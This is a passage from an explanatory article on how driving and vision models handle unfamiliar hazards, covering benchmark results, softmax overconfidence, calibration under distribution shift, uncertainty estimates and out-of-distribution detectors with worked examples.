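ExceptionDrive, from September 2026, tests how driving models react to new hazards in real images. Luo and colleagues used image-editing software to insert hazards, such as a collapsed road surface or a pedestrian stepping out, into nuScenes scenes, and left the rest of each scene unchanged. After a vision-language model reviewed the edits, 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes remained. People checked 168 of these pairs and accepted 163.

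Seven planners then predicted a path for both versions of each scene. Luo and colleagues counted a path as unsafe if the car's outline would enter the hazard or an area it had to avoid. The unsafe rate ranged from 78.1% to 92.1%. The planners shifted their paths in response to the edits by 1.25 to 2.2 metres on average, but often too little or in the wrong direction.

Language models gave no obvious advantage here either. The four planners built on them had unsafe rates between 78.9% and 83.4%, while ST-P3, a 2022 planner without one, had the lowest rate overall.

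The 78% unsafe rate comes from a test that scores one predicted path, so it is not a crash rate. A real car keeps replanning as it gets closer and might still brake in time. The result still suggests that these planners would react late, which matters most when a person steps out a few metres ahead.

Luo and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they asked a small vision-language model to choose among five broad strategies, including slowing down and stopping. It chose acceptably in 51.9% of cases by itself, and in 70.7% when a second model first gave it a structured note about the hazard. However, the second model had the benchmark's own list of hazard types to work from, and nobody could give it such a list for hazards that engineers haven't thought of.

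### Video models and dashcam clips

A car can't work out how to handle a situation that its model has misunderstood. In November 2026, Manalu and colleagues tested how well 25 video language models understand unusual events in 1,709 dashcam clips. Each model saw 16 frames from a clip and answered five differently worded questions. Another language model compared each answer with a human-checked description and accepted the answer only if it got the cause, the road users involved and the timing right. On a sample, its judgments agreed almost perfectly with human ones.

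The best result was 46.5%, from OpenAI's GPT-5 when it was asked whether anything unusual or dangerous was happening and why. It answered "yes" to the first part in 97.8% of clips, but this is weak evidence that GPT-5 can detect unusual events, because every clip contained one and a program that always said "yes" would have scored 100%. When GPT-5 was asked only to describe the scene, with no mention of danger, its accuracy was 31.2%. A car's software would be in a similar position, because nobody tells it when to look for danger.

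The models missed hazards, invented vehicles and described collisions as near misses. Extra size helped only a little. The largest version of Qwen3-VL averaged 20.7% and the smallest 18.5%, though the largest has about 29 times as many parameters. Models trained specifically on driving did worst, with none averaging above 10.1%. Showing GPT-5 only the frames around the event raised its average by less than four points, so finding the event among ordinary frames was not the main difficulty.

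These scores support only limited conclusions, because stronger general models than GPT-5 have since appeared and a driver can avoid a hazard without being able to explain exactly what caused it. Still, a system that relies on verbal reasoning to handle rare events must base that reasoning on what is actually on the road.

### From simulators to real roads

The great advantage of a simulator is that engineers control the scene. When two routes differ only in a warning sign, the sign is very likely the reason for any difference in driving. Engineers can also repeat a dangerous scene without hurting anyone. But Fail2Drive can't show how often a commercial car would meet such scenes or how it would handle them, and Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that its results transfer directly to real roads.

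Shortcuts are probably worse in models trained in CARLA than in production cars. CARLA reuses a small set of objects, and in its current version pedestrians appear only when a scenario involves them. A model can therefore learn to react to every pedestrian, whereas a week of recordings from a real city would include many pedestrians who require no reaction. Models can also learn shortcuts from regularities in real data, as with the detector that missed people in yellow clothing, but real data are much more varied.

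Driving models also often fail in photorealistic scenes. *AutoAgent0* reports results on NavSafe-∞, a photorealistic benchmark with 280 dangerous scenarios, where the best unassisted model, DrivoR, completed only 50.7%. DrivoR also had the worst unsafe rate on ExceptionDrive. The two tests measure different things, and a company that used only one of them to choose a planner could easily choose badly. Simulators that reconstruct scenes from real recordings give more realistic sensor data, but *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) notes that they are still too expensive for large numbers of repeated runs and that there is no settled way to certify their geometry.

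Developers can fairly object that most of these tests examine a bare model, while a commercial car has more sensors, far more training data and separate safety checks. Waymo's low count of serious injuries suggests that a complete system can be safe on average even if its models have gaps. *AutoAgent0* tested a version of this idea by adding an independent detector and fixed rules that check every proposed path, and using a language model to choose another manoeuvre when no path passes. On Fail2Drive's changed routes, these additions raised BridgeDrive's success rate from 75.0% to 85.3%, and that of the weaker SparseDriveV2 from 52.7% to 81.0%.

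Adding only the rules cut SparseDriveV2's collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but also slightly lowered its success rate across all routes, because the car often stopped and had no way to continue. The full system completed 83.4% of routes, with 0.145 collisions per route. Giving it exact information about the scene raised success to 90.3%, so better perception would help this system a good deal. Its recovery decisions currently take seconds, which is acceptable when the car is stopped at a blocked road but much too slow when a child runs into the street.

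*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines existing driving models with programmed skills for tasks such as merging and passing obstacles. AI coding agents revise the skills after studying failures. Before any revision on Fail2Drive, the system raised SimLingo's success rate across both sets of routes from 67.2% to 80.0%, which is evidence of generalisation. The rate reached 92.0% after revision on Fail2Drive, showing how much easier a scene becomes once developers have seen it.

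Huang and colleagues also tested whether the learned model was still needed. On 62 Bench2Drive routes, the full system succeeded on 60 and the learned model alone on 39. When they replaced the learned model with a rule-based motion planner and kept everything else, the system succeeded on only 27.

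## Why a model can be confident and wrong

A classifier can report 99% confidence about a kind of object that was never in its training data, partly because of the way it computes confidence. Failures in unfamiliar scenes would be much less dangerous if a model's confidence always dropped first, because a car could then slow down or request remote assistance, and a medical system could pass the scan to a doctor.

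### From scores to probabilities

A classifier first computes one score for each class, with higher scores for better matches. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. With $K$ classes and scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}},$$

and the largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence.

Suppose the classes are car, adult and barrier, and an image gets scores of 8, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 2,981, 7.4 and 2.7, so "car" gets 2,981 out of 2,991, or 99.7%. Any image with these scores gets the same 99.7%, whether it shows a car or a hay bale. Since the three must add up to 1, low probabilities for "adult" and "barrier" force a high one for "car".

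Softmax also depends only on the differences between the scores, so their overall level has no effect. Scores of −92, −98 and −99 give 99.7% for "car" too, even if they mean the image matches all three classes very badly.

In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) tested two standard classifiers on kinds of image that neither had a class for. Both were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The classifiers assigned microscope images and images of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art made of geometric and floral patterns, to many unrelated ImageNet classes.

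Training also tends to raise confidence. With the usual logarithmic loss, a correct answer given 99.7% probability has a loss of about 0.003. Doubling the class scores from 8, 2 and 1 to 16, 4 and 2 raises the probability to 99.9993% and cuts the loss to 0.000007. Training can therefore keep lowering the average loss by enlarging the scores, even after the model classifies every training example correctly. The loss contains no term for images outside the training set, so it doesn't discourage large scores on them.

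### Far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for one common type of network, overconfidence is unavoidable on sufficiently extreme inputs. These networks are built from ReLUs, simple units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the score for class $k$ is a linear function of the input $x$:

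$$f_k(x)=v_k\cdot x+a_k .$$

Multiplying every pixel value in an image by a steadily growing number $\alpha$ moves the input outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't return to a region after leaving it, and since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one. From then on, the score for class $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k$. If one class has the largest $v_k\cdot x$, its lead over each other class grows at a constant rate, so its softmax probability approaches 100%. This happens in almost every direction, as long as no two classes have identical $v_k$ in the final region.

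Suppose the image with scores of 8, 2 and 1 already lies in its final region and the constants $a_k$ are zero. Doubling the input doubles the scores, which raises confidence from 99.7% to 99.9993%. Doubling it again reduces the combined probability of the other two classes to about 1 in 26 billion, although the input now resembles the training data even less.

Hein and colleagues also tested this with random noise. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, typically reached 99.9% confidence when they multiplied the noise by about 8. For a classifier of handwritten digits, multiplying by 1.5 was enough.

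The theorem explains little about most real edge cases. Pixel values have a maximum, so no camera can produce an image eight times brighter than white. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images. It also doesn't cover transformers, a newer type of network whose scores aren't linear within regions. More importantly, most edge cases lie close to the training data. A person in a yellow vest differs from a person in a grey coat only in a small part of the image, and a handheld stop sign looks almost the same as a fixed one. High confidence in such cases is more likely to come from shortcuts and missing examples than from the geometry of distant regions.

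Other results in the same paper are more relevant to ordinary images. Hein and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 classifier in the usual way and another to give all ten classes equal probability on noise. The table shows each classifier's average confidence.

| Images | Usual training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
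| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar set with other classes | 76.4% | 76.4% |

Training with noise lowered the model's confidence on noise to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, and greatly reduced its confidence on images of house numbers. It made no difference on photographs that resembled the training data but showed other things. Those photographs are much closer to what a car's camera is likely to record.

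### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. To measure this, researchers run the model on labelled test images, sort the answers into bins by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE),

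$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall in bin $b$, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin.

For example, suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. One bin contains 800 answers with an average confidence of 95%, and 85% of those answers are right. The other contains 200 answers with an average confidence of 60%, and 60% of those are right. The ECE is $0.8\times10+0.2\times0=8$ percentage points.

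A model with a low ECE can still give misleading confidence scores. As Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving every input the same probabilities, matching each class's overall frequency. Its confidence would then be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Rare failures also hardly affect the ECE. If one image in 1,000 shows a child and the model labels every such child a barrier with 99% confidence, these mistakes add at most about 0.1 percentage points to the ECE.

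Engineers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same number $T$ before softmax. With $T=2$, scores of 8, 2 and 1 become 4, 1 and 0.5, and confidence falls from 99.7% to 92.6%, but the top class stays the same. Engineers choose $T$ using labelled images kept out of training, and the model's confidence is then usually well calibrated on similar images.

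A calibrated model may not stay calibrated under distribution shift, because calibration depends on the mix of images as well as on the model. Suppose that nine in ten of the images to which a model assigns 90% confidence are clear and the rest are foggy, and that it gets all the clear ones right and all the foggy ones wrong. It is right 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated at that confidence level. In a foggy week, half the images with 90% confidence might be foggy, and the model would then be right only 50% of the time, even though it had not changed.

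### Calibration tests under shift

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of methods for this problem. They distorted test images in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five strengths each. On distorted CIFAR-10 images, temperature scaling cut the median expected calibration error (ECE) from 12.7 percentage points to 4.9, but the ECE was still at least 18.0 points on the worst quarter of the distortions. An ensemble, which averages the probabilities from several separately trained networks, did better, with a median of 3.7 points and at least 11.0 on its worst quarter. Calibration got worse with stronger distortion for every method.

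Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer image models were instead underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time, but its confidence was too low, giving it an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4 percentage points. The three models' ECE fell as the researchers distorted the images more strongly.

This is good news, but it is partly the result of two errors cancelling out. Some models started out too cautious, and distortion brought their confidence and accuracy closer together by lowering accuracy more. Temperature scaling removes that initial caution. For EVA, another of the recent models, scaling made the ECE 1.8 points worse at the second-strongest level of distortion and 3.4 points worse at the strongest.

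The improvement didn't carry over to medical images either. When Hekler and colleagues retrained the models on photographs of skin lesions and tested them on distorted versions, calibration got worse as accuracy fell, just as it had in older models. They think the robustness on ImageNet came mainly from pretraining on vast numbers of similar photographs, and few medical developers have that many medical images.

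Artificial distortions only approximate real changes. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested eight tasks with mostly natural shifts, such as changes in mammography scanner, tissue staining method or wildlife camera location. Models adapted from large pretrained ones were better calibrated than models trained from scratch on both familiar and shifted images.

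Roschewitz and colleagues also improved the calibration of single models under shift by adding photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the images they used for recalibration. About one texture for every ten ordinary images was enough, though the textures often made calibration on familiar images worse. The added textures may explain why recalibration helped in their tests but made calibration worse for EVA. Recalibrating an underconfident model on familiar images alone raises its confidence, while adding images that belong to no class probably lowers it.

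### Two kinds of uncertainty

A confidence of 50% can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself, and more training data wouldn't remove it. For example, a photograph taken at dusk may be too dark for anyone to tell whether the figure in it is a child or an adult. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) attributes the second kind, epistemic uncertainty, to limited, biased or incomplete training data. A model that trained on almost no wheelchairs has little basis for identifying one, even in a sharp photograph.

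The two kinds of uncertainty have different remedies. A better camera or a second sensor may help with the dark photograph, while the wheelchair requires more training examples. But a single softmax output doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, and a network can give 99% confidence even when epistemic uncertainty is high.

One way to separate the two is to compare many networks that all fit the training data. Let $w$ be the weights of one such network and $p(y\mid x,w)$ the probabilities it gives for input $x$. Entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is 0 when one class gets everything and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. The entropy of the networks' average answer then splits into two parts:

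$$H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_w[p(y\mid x,w)]\bigr)=\mathbb{E}_w\bigl[H(p(y\mid x,w))\bigr]+I(y;w\mid x).$$

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual networks, an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which measures how much the networks disagree and is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The table shows the calculation for two networks choosing between "child" and "adult".

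| Probability of "child" from each network | Total entropy (bits) | Average individual entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 99% and 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The average answer is 50% in the first two rows, but the networks disagree only in the second. The third row is the dangerous one, because the numbers would be the same if the figure were an adult and both networks were wrong.

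### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

Engineers build an ensemble by training the same kind of network several times from different random starting weights. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks but found that five gave most of the benefit. Five networks still take about five times as much computation per image as one, which is a serious drawback in a moving car.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. The software draws many sets of weights from this distribution, runs the network with each, and compares the answers. The exact distribution is too hard to compute for a large network, so engineers use approximations.

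Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained networks on 5,000 handwritten digits. For each test, they drew 500 sets of weights and used disagreement among the resulting networks to pick out images of clothing. The AUROC, here the chance that a random clothing image scores as stranger than a random digit, was 0.94, compared with 0.79 for the entropy of a single ordinary network's predictions.

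Disagreement worked much worse when the networks were closely related. In a second experiment, Raina and Schmah trained on CIFAR-10 and centred the distribution on the weights of a network pretrained on ImageNet. On photographs of textures, the AUROC was 0.56 for disagreement, barely better than guessing, and 0.97 for total entropy. The sampled networks probably stayed so close to the pretrained one that they mostly gave the same answers.

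Networks with very different weights can still make the same mistake if they learned from the same data. Ten networks trained on X-rays in which most patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain would probably all learn to detect the drain. They would then confidently miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient, with almost no disagreement. Disagreement within an ensemble measures how much an answer depends on random details of training, so it can't expose an error that the data lead every network to make.

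Ensembles are still worth using where there is enough computing power. Roschewitz and colleagues note that earlier studies disagreed about whether ensembles are better calibrated than their members. In their own tests, ensembles of three networks were better calibrated under shift than single networks with every recalibration method tested.

### Confidence in vision-language models

A vision-language model outputs text, so researchers can prompt it for its confidence as a number. They can also repeat the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer.

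In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on questions about X-rays and other medical images. They first measured confidence by sampling 20 answers to each question, and found every model overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-32B, the most accurate, was right 65.1% of the time with an average confidence of 95.4%. Size made little difference, and the smallest Qwen3-VL model, with 2 billion parameters, was about as overconfident as the one with 32 billion.

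Stated confidence was generally worse calibrated. For the mid-sized models, its expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 24.3 percentage points on questions with a fixed choice of answers, such as yes or no, and 41.9 points on open questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did little to help.

Byun and colleagues reduced these errors to about 4 points by recalibrating with Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from confidence to accuracy on labelled examples. But the curve always rises, so the answers stay in the same order of confidence. For InternVL3-8B, a right answer to a fixed-choice question had higher stated confidence than a wrong one only about 52% of the time, before and after recalibration. A doctor would get a realistic idea of the model's overall accuracy but almost no help in deciding which answers to check. The labelled examples also came from the same question sets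 as the test, so the result doesn't show how well recalibration would work at a new hospital.

To improve the ordering, the researchers added a second signal based on the model's answers to the original image and to a slightly altered copy. This raised the average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones by 5.3 percentage points, and most of the gain came on open questions.

Further training can directly improve a model's stated confidence. Carman (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, fine-tuned two models for medical questions and cut their calibration error by at least 60% without reducing accuracy. Some of the training data came from removing the image or corrupting the text, which shows how much an answer depends on the image. A model can often guess a plausible answer from the question alone. *VL-Calibration* (2026) argues that such guesses can hide uncertainty about the image,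 and trains models to state their confidence in what they see and in their reasoning separately.

A model's stated confidence may not be tied to its reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) examined how Qwen3-VL-8B's stated confidence changed when parts of the preceding text, such as the image description, varied. Confidence in the visual part hardly changed in about 64% to 73% of cases. For a model trained with *VL-Calibration*, the range was 70% to 79%. Such confidence scores may match accuracy on average but still contain little information about a particular answer.

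In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026), Mammen, Mammen and colleagues tested five models of up to about 10 billion parameters on driving scenes with artificial glare, fog, motion blur and lens obstructions. On questions about nuScenes images, glare cut the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42.1% to 29.5%. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 49.5 to 63.4 percentage points. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, as these figures suggest, its average confidence was about 92% without glare and 93% with it, so a car programmed to slow down when confidence fell would not have slowed down.

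The effect varied a good deal between models and tasks. Glare lowered the accuracy of Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 on the same questions from 50.0% to 45.1% and raised its ECE by less than three points. None of the distortions changed any model's accuracy much on questions from French driving-theory tests. DriveFusionQA-4B, a model specialised for driving, became slightly more accurate and better calibrated on the nuScenes questions under glare. But a separate uncertainty score became worse at picking out its wrong answers, with AUROC falling from 0.62 to 0.55.

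## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a model stays more than 90% confident in heavy glare, a car that relies on that confidence will not slow down. Engineers can add a separate detector that scores how familiar each input looks and raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. They usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images kept out of training. The standard measure, FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts at that threshold. Lower is better, and a detector that guessed at random would score 95%.

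*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests the main families of detector and argues that nearly all of them measure something other than unfamiliarity.

### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest detector uses the maximum softmax probability, which is just the classifier's confidence. A low value means that the classifier can't decide between the classes it knows. The energy score uses the class scores before softmax turns them into probabilities:

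$$E(x)=\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}.$$

An image with scores of 8, 2 and 1 has an energy of about 8, and one with scores of −92, −98 and −99 has an energy of about −92. Softmax gives the top class 99.7% in both cases, so it loses information about how well the image matches the known classes overall, which energy keeps.

Neither score helps if an unfamiliar object matches a known class well. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It classified the dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it classified real trucks. Training did not push the network to learn features that distinguish trucks from dogs, because learning them would not have reduced its loss on cars and trucks.

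A classifier can also give familiar images low confidence. Many ImageNet photographs show several things at once, so more than one label is right and the classifier divides its probability between them. When Li and colleagues used confidence-based scores to separate such photographs from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

The same study also tested 14 ImageNet models on textures, nature photographs and ordinary photographs of things outside the models' 1,000 classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, maximum softmax probability accepted an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones (the FPR95), with a range of 44.8% to 83.2%. Energy and two similar scores averaged over 60%. A car whose detector had these error rates would treat most unfamiliar objects as familiar.

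### Distance from the training features

Other detectors use a network's features, the list of numbers it computes just before the class scores. To build a Mahalanobis detector, engineers first compute the features of every training image. They then work out the average $\mu_c$ for each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary around those averages. For a new image with features $h$, the detector computes the distance to the nearest class:

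$$d(x)=\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c).$$

The matrix gives deviations less weight where the features normally vary a lot. If the features vary independently, a difference of 3 adds 9 to the distance along a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.09 along one with a standard deviation of 10. A nearest-neighbour detector is simpler and measures the distance to the closest training images.

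A large distance shows that the image's features are unusual, but those features may not capture what makes the object new. Li and colleagues trained a network on aircraft, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs almost completely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on dogs was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

To find out how much information the features contained, the researchers trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. The classifier still couldn't fully separate the harder sets, though a more flexible one might have done somewhat better. Irrelevant features caused much of the remaining error. Keeping only the most useful features raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features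 for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image made other kinds harder to detect. Engineers therefore can't choose the features in advance if they don't know what a car will encounter.

The ranking of detectors also changes with the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) tested several detectors on house numbers, textures and two collections of scenes. The table shows the average FPR95.

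| Detector | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 31.5% | 57.0% |
| Energy | 42.2% | 54.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 33.4% | 73.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 24.1% | 53.3% |
| Counterfactual distance | 25.8% | 22.3% |

The last row gives results for their own method, which measures how far an image's features would have to move to change the classifier's answer. It assumes that unfamiliar images lie close to the boundaries between classes. The result on CIFAR-100 is impressive, but Li and colleagues found unfamiliar classes, such as striped textures, that an ImageNet model placed far from any boundary.

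### Training with unfamiliar examples

In outlier exposure, engineers train the classifier on a second set of images that belong to none of its classes, and penalise it for being confident about them. The loss becomes

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\bigl[\ell(f(x),y)\bigr]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\bigl[\ell(f(x'),u)\bigr],$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $u$ gives every class the same probability and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The noise training that Hein and colleagues tried was one version of this. A low confidence score then means either that the classifier can't choose between classes or that the image resembles the outliers.

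When Li and colleagues applied outlier exposure to a CIFAR-10 classifier, it detected most kinds of unfamiliar image better, though not handwritten digits. But its accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered images of familiar things, such as blurred photographs or pictures from another source. A car trained this way might get better at flagging a hay bale but worse at recognising a pedestrian in fog.

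Engineers can also add an "unknown" class and train the classifier to put outliers in it. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unknowns. It put bottles and cans in the unknown class, presumably because they look like cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. An unknown class is therefore useful when engineers can predict roughly what the unknowns will look like. This is easier in a factory, where the same few faults may recur, than on a road, where each new unknown may have little in common with the last.

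### Modelling the training data

A density model estimates $p(x)$, the probability density of an image under the training distribution, without using class labels. This seems the most direct approach, since an unfamiliar image ought to be improbable. But what engineers want to know is the probability that an image came from somewhere else. By Bayes' rule, the odds of that are

$$\frac{P(\text{unfamiliar}\mid x)}{P(\text{familiar}\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid\text{unfamiliar})}{p(x\mid\text{familiar})}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

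where $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. A density model supplies only the denominator of the first fraction.

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single measurement. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the familiar data assigns −2 and 2 the same density, although only 2 is likely to be unfamiliar. Its AUROC is 0.86. Scoring larger values as more unfamiliar gives 0.92, so the perfect density model is not the best detector.

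Density also depends on details that may not matter. If a collection has equal numbers of dogs and cats but 1,000 breeds of dog and only 10 of cat, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captured the breeds would assign every dog a much lower density than any cat. Image generators can also reconstruct kinds of images they never trained on. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet often reconstructed noisy pictures of unfamiliar textures accurately, so its reconstruction error was a weak indicator that they were new.

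### More data, larger models and a choice of goals

Epistemic uncertainty looks like a better candidate because it reflects a lack of training data. Li and colleagues estimated it for a classifier of aircraft, dogs and trucks, and found that the estimate became less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs as they added more training images of those three classes. With more data, the plausible versions of the classifier agreed more closely, even about things that none of them had seen. With unlimited images of the three classes, the disagreement would vanish, even though the classifier could still encounter unfamiliar objects such as hay bales.

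Larger models and broader pretraining help, because a model that has learned to recognise more things has more features that might distinguish a new one, but the improvement is slow. The largest model tested, a version of Meta's DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5 percentage points of error caused by features that didn't separate familiar from unfamiliar photographs.

Li and colleagues recommend that engineers first decide whether they want a model to generalise to unfamiliar inputs or to detect them. A hospital that buys a new scanner probably wants its model to keep reading scans correctly, not to flag every image as different. Training a model to be unsure about altered images works against that goal. For detecting new kinds of object, they recommend methods that try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, and they consider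 broad pretraining helpful.

The scores may still be useful, even though the critique of what they measure is persuasive. A detector that catches a third of unfamiliar objects may be worth having if its false alarms cause little disruption. And a car strictly needs to determine only whether it can handle an object safely, not whether the object is new.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) are more optimistic. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, they found that the best detector for a classifier depends partly on how tightly its features cluster by class, which engineers can measure without any unfamiliar images. They used this to predict a shortlist of detectors for a type of network that the predictor hadn't trained on. Compared with any single fixed choice, the best detector on the shortlist cut the average shortfall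 from the best available detector by 55% to 80%. This would help engineers choose a detector, but no detector can recover information that the features don't contain.

### When detection is possible in theory

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether training on familiar examples alone can guarantee a good detector. It defines detection as learnable if, for every permitted kind of unfamiliar input, the detector's error approaches the lowest possible error as the number of training examples grows.

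"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" (Fang et al., 2022) proves that detection isn't learnable without restrictions on the unfamiliar inputs. One obstacle is overlap. If a distant blur could be either a pedestrian or a delivery robot that the model has never seen, no detector can be right about both. Even without overlap, detection isn't learnable for a broad class of detectors with limited complexity. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the examples don't show whether a gap contains familiar things that the sample missed or something new.

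Detection becomes possible under extra conditions. For standard neural networks, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, one such condition is a finite number of possible inputs. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are more than $10^{120{,}000}$ possible greyscale images of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 brightness levels, so no training set could cover a meaningful share of them.

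A more useful condition is a minimum gap, where every unfamiliar input is more than a distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. A detector can then safely accept anything within $\tau$ of a training example, and as examples accumulate, the accepted area grows to cover nearly all familiar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection is learnable under this condition, although the number of examples needed may have no fixed limit. They also proved that detection is learnable without the gap if the probability densities vary smoothly and familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap.

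A gap is plausible if the model was trained on handwritten digits and the new image shows a forest. It's much less plausible for a hand-held stop sign, which differs from a fixed one in only a few pixels. With a tiny $\tau$, the detector would also need an enormous number of examples to cover ordinary driving. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Their longer paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the impossibility results to detectors judged by AUROC.

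### False alarms on the road

Unfamiliar objects are so rare on the road that even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. A camera running at 10 frames a second records 36,000 frames an hour. If the detector accepts 95% of familiar frames, it raises about 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the detector misses 60% of those, slightly fewer than in the ImageNet tests. The share of alarms that are real is then

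$$\frac{0.0001\times0.4}{0.0001\times0.4+0.9999\times0.05}\approx0.0008,$$

or about one in 1,250. Even a detector that missed nothing would be right in only about one alarm in 500. A car can't brake for every alarm, and a fleet of 4,000 cars would send its remote staff about 7 million requests an hour.

A stricter alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar objects. Tracking over time can work better, because a real object usually stays in view for many frames. Suppose the car reacts only if at least 4 of the 10 frames in a second trigger an alarm. If errors in different frames were independent, false alarms would fall to about 4 an hour, and the car would detect 62% of unfamiliar objects that stayed in view for the full second. About one in 18 of the car's reactions would then be to an unfamiliar object.

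Errors in neighbouring frames are strongly correlated, though. A shadow that looks strange in one frame will probably look strange a tenth of a second later, and a detector that accepts a dog as a truck may keep doing so. If all ten frames in a second always gave the same result, the car would have 180 false alarms an hour and still miss 60% of the objects. The true figures probably lie between this case and full independence, and engineers have to measure them on continuous recordings.

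Agreement between sensors involves a similar trade-off. Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector have the same error rates as before and make mistakes independently.

| Rule for reacting | False alarms per hour | Unfamiliar frames noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1,800 | 40% |
| Both sensors raise an alarm | 90 | 16% |
| Either sensor raises an alarm | 3,510 | 64% |

Giving the sensors different jobs may be more useful. If lidar measures a solid object half a metre high in the lane, the car can avoid it without knowing what it is. A detector that relies on classifying lidar points doesn't have this advantage. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025), which presents lidar recordings with strange objects placed on roads, reports that the models it tested tended to confidently label those objects as ordinary.

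### Road-anomaly benchmarks

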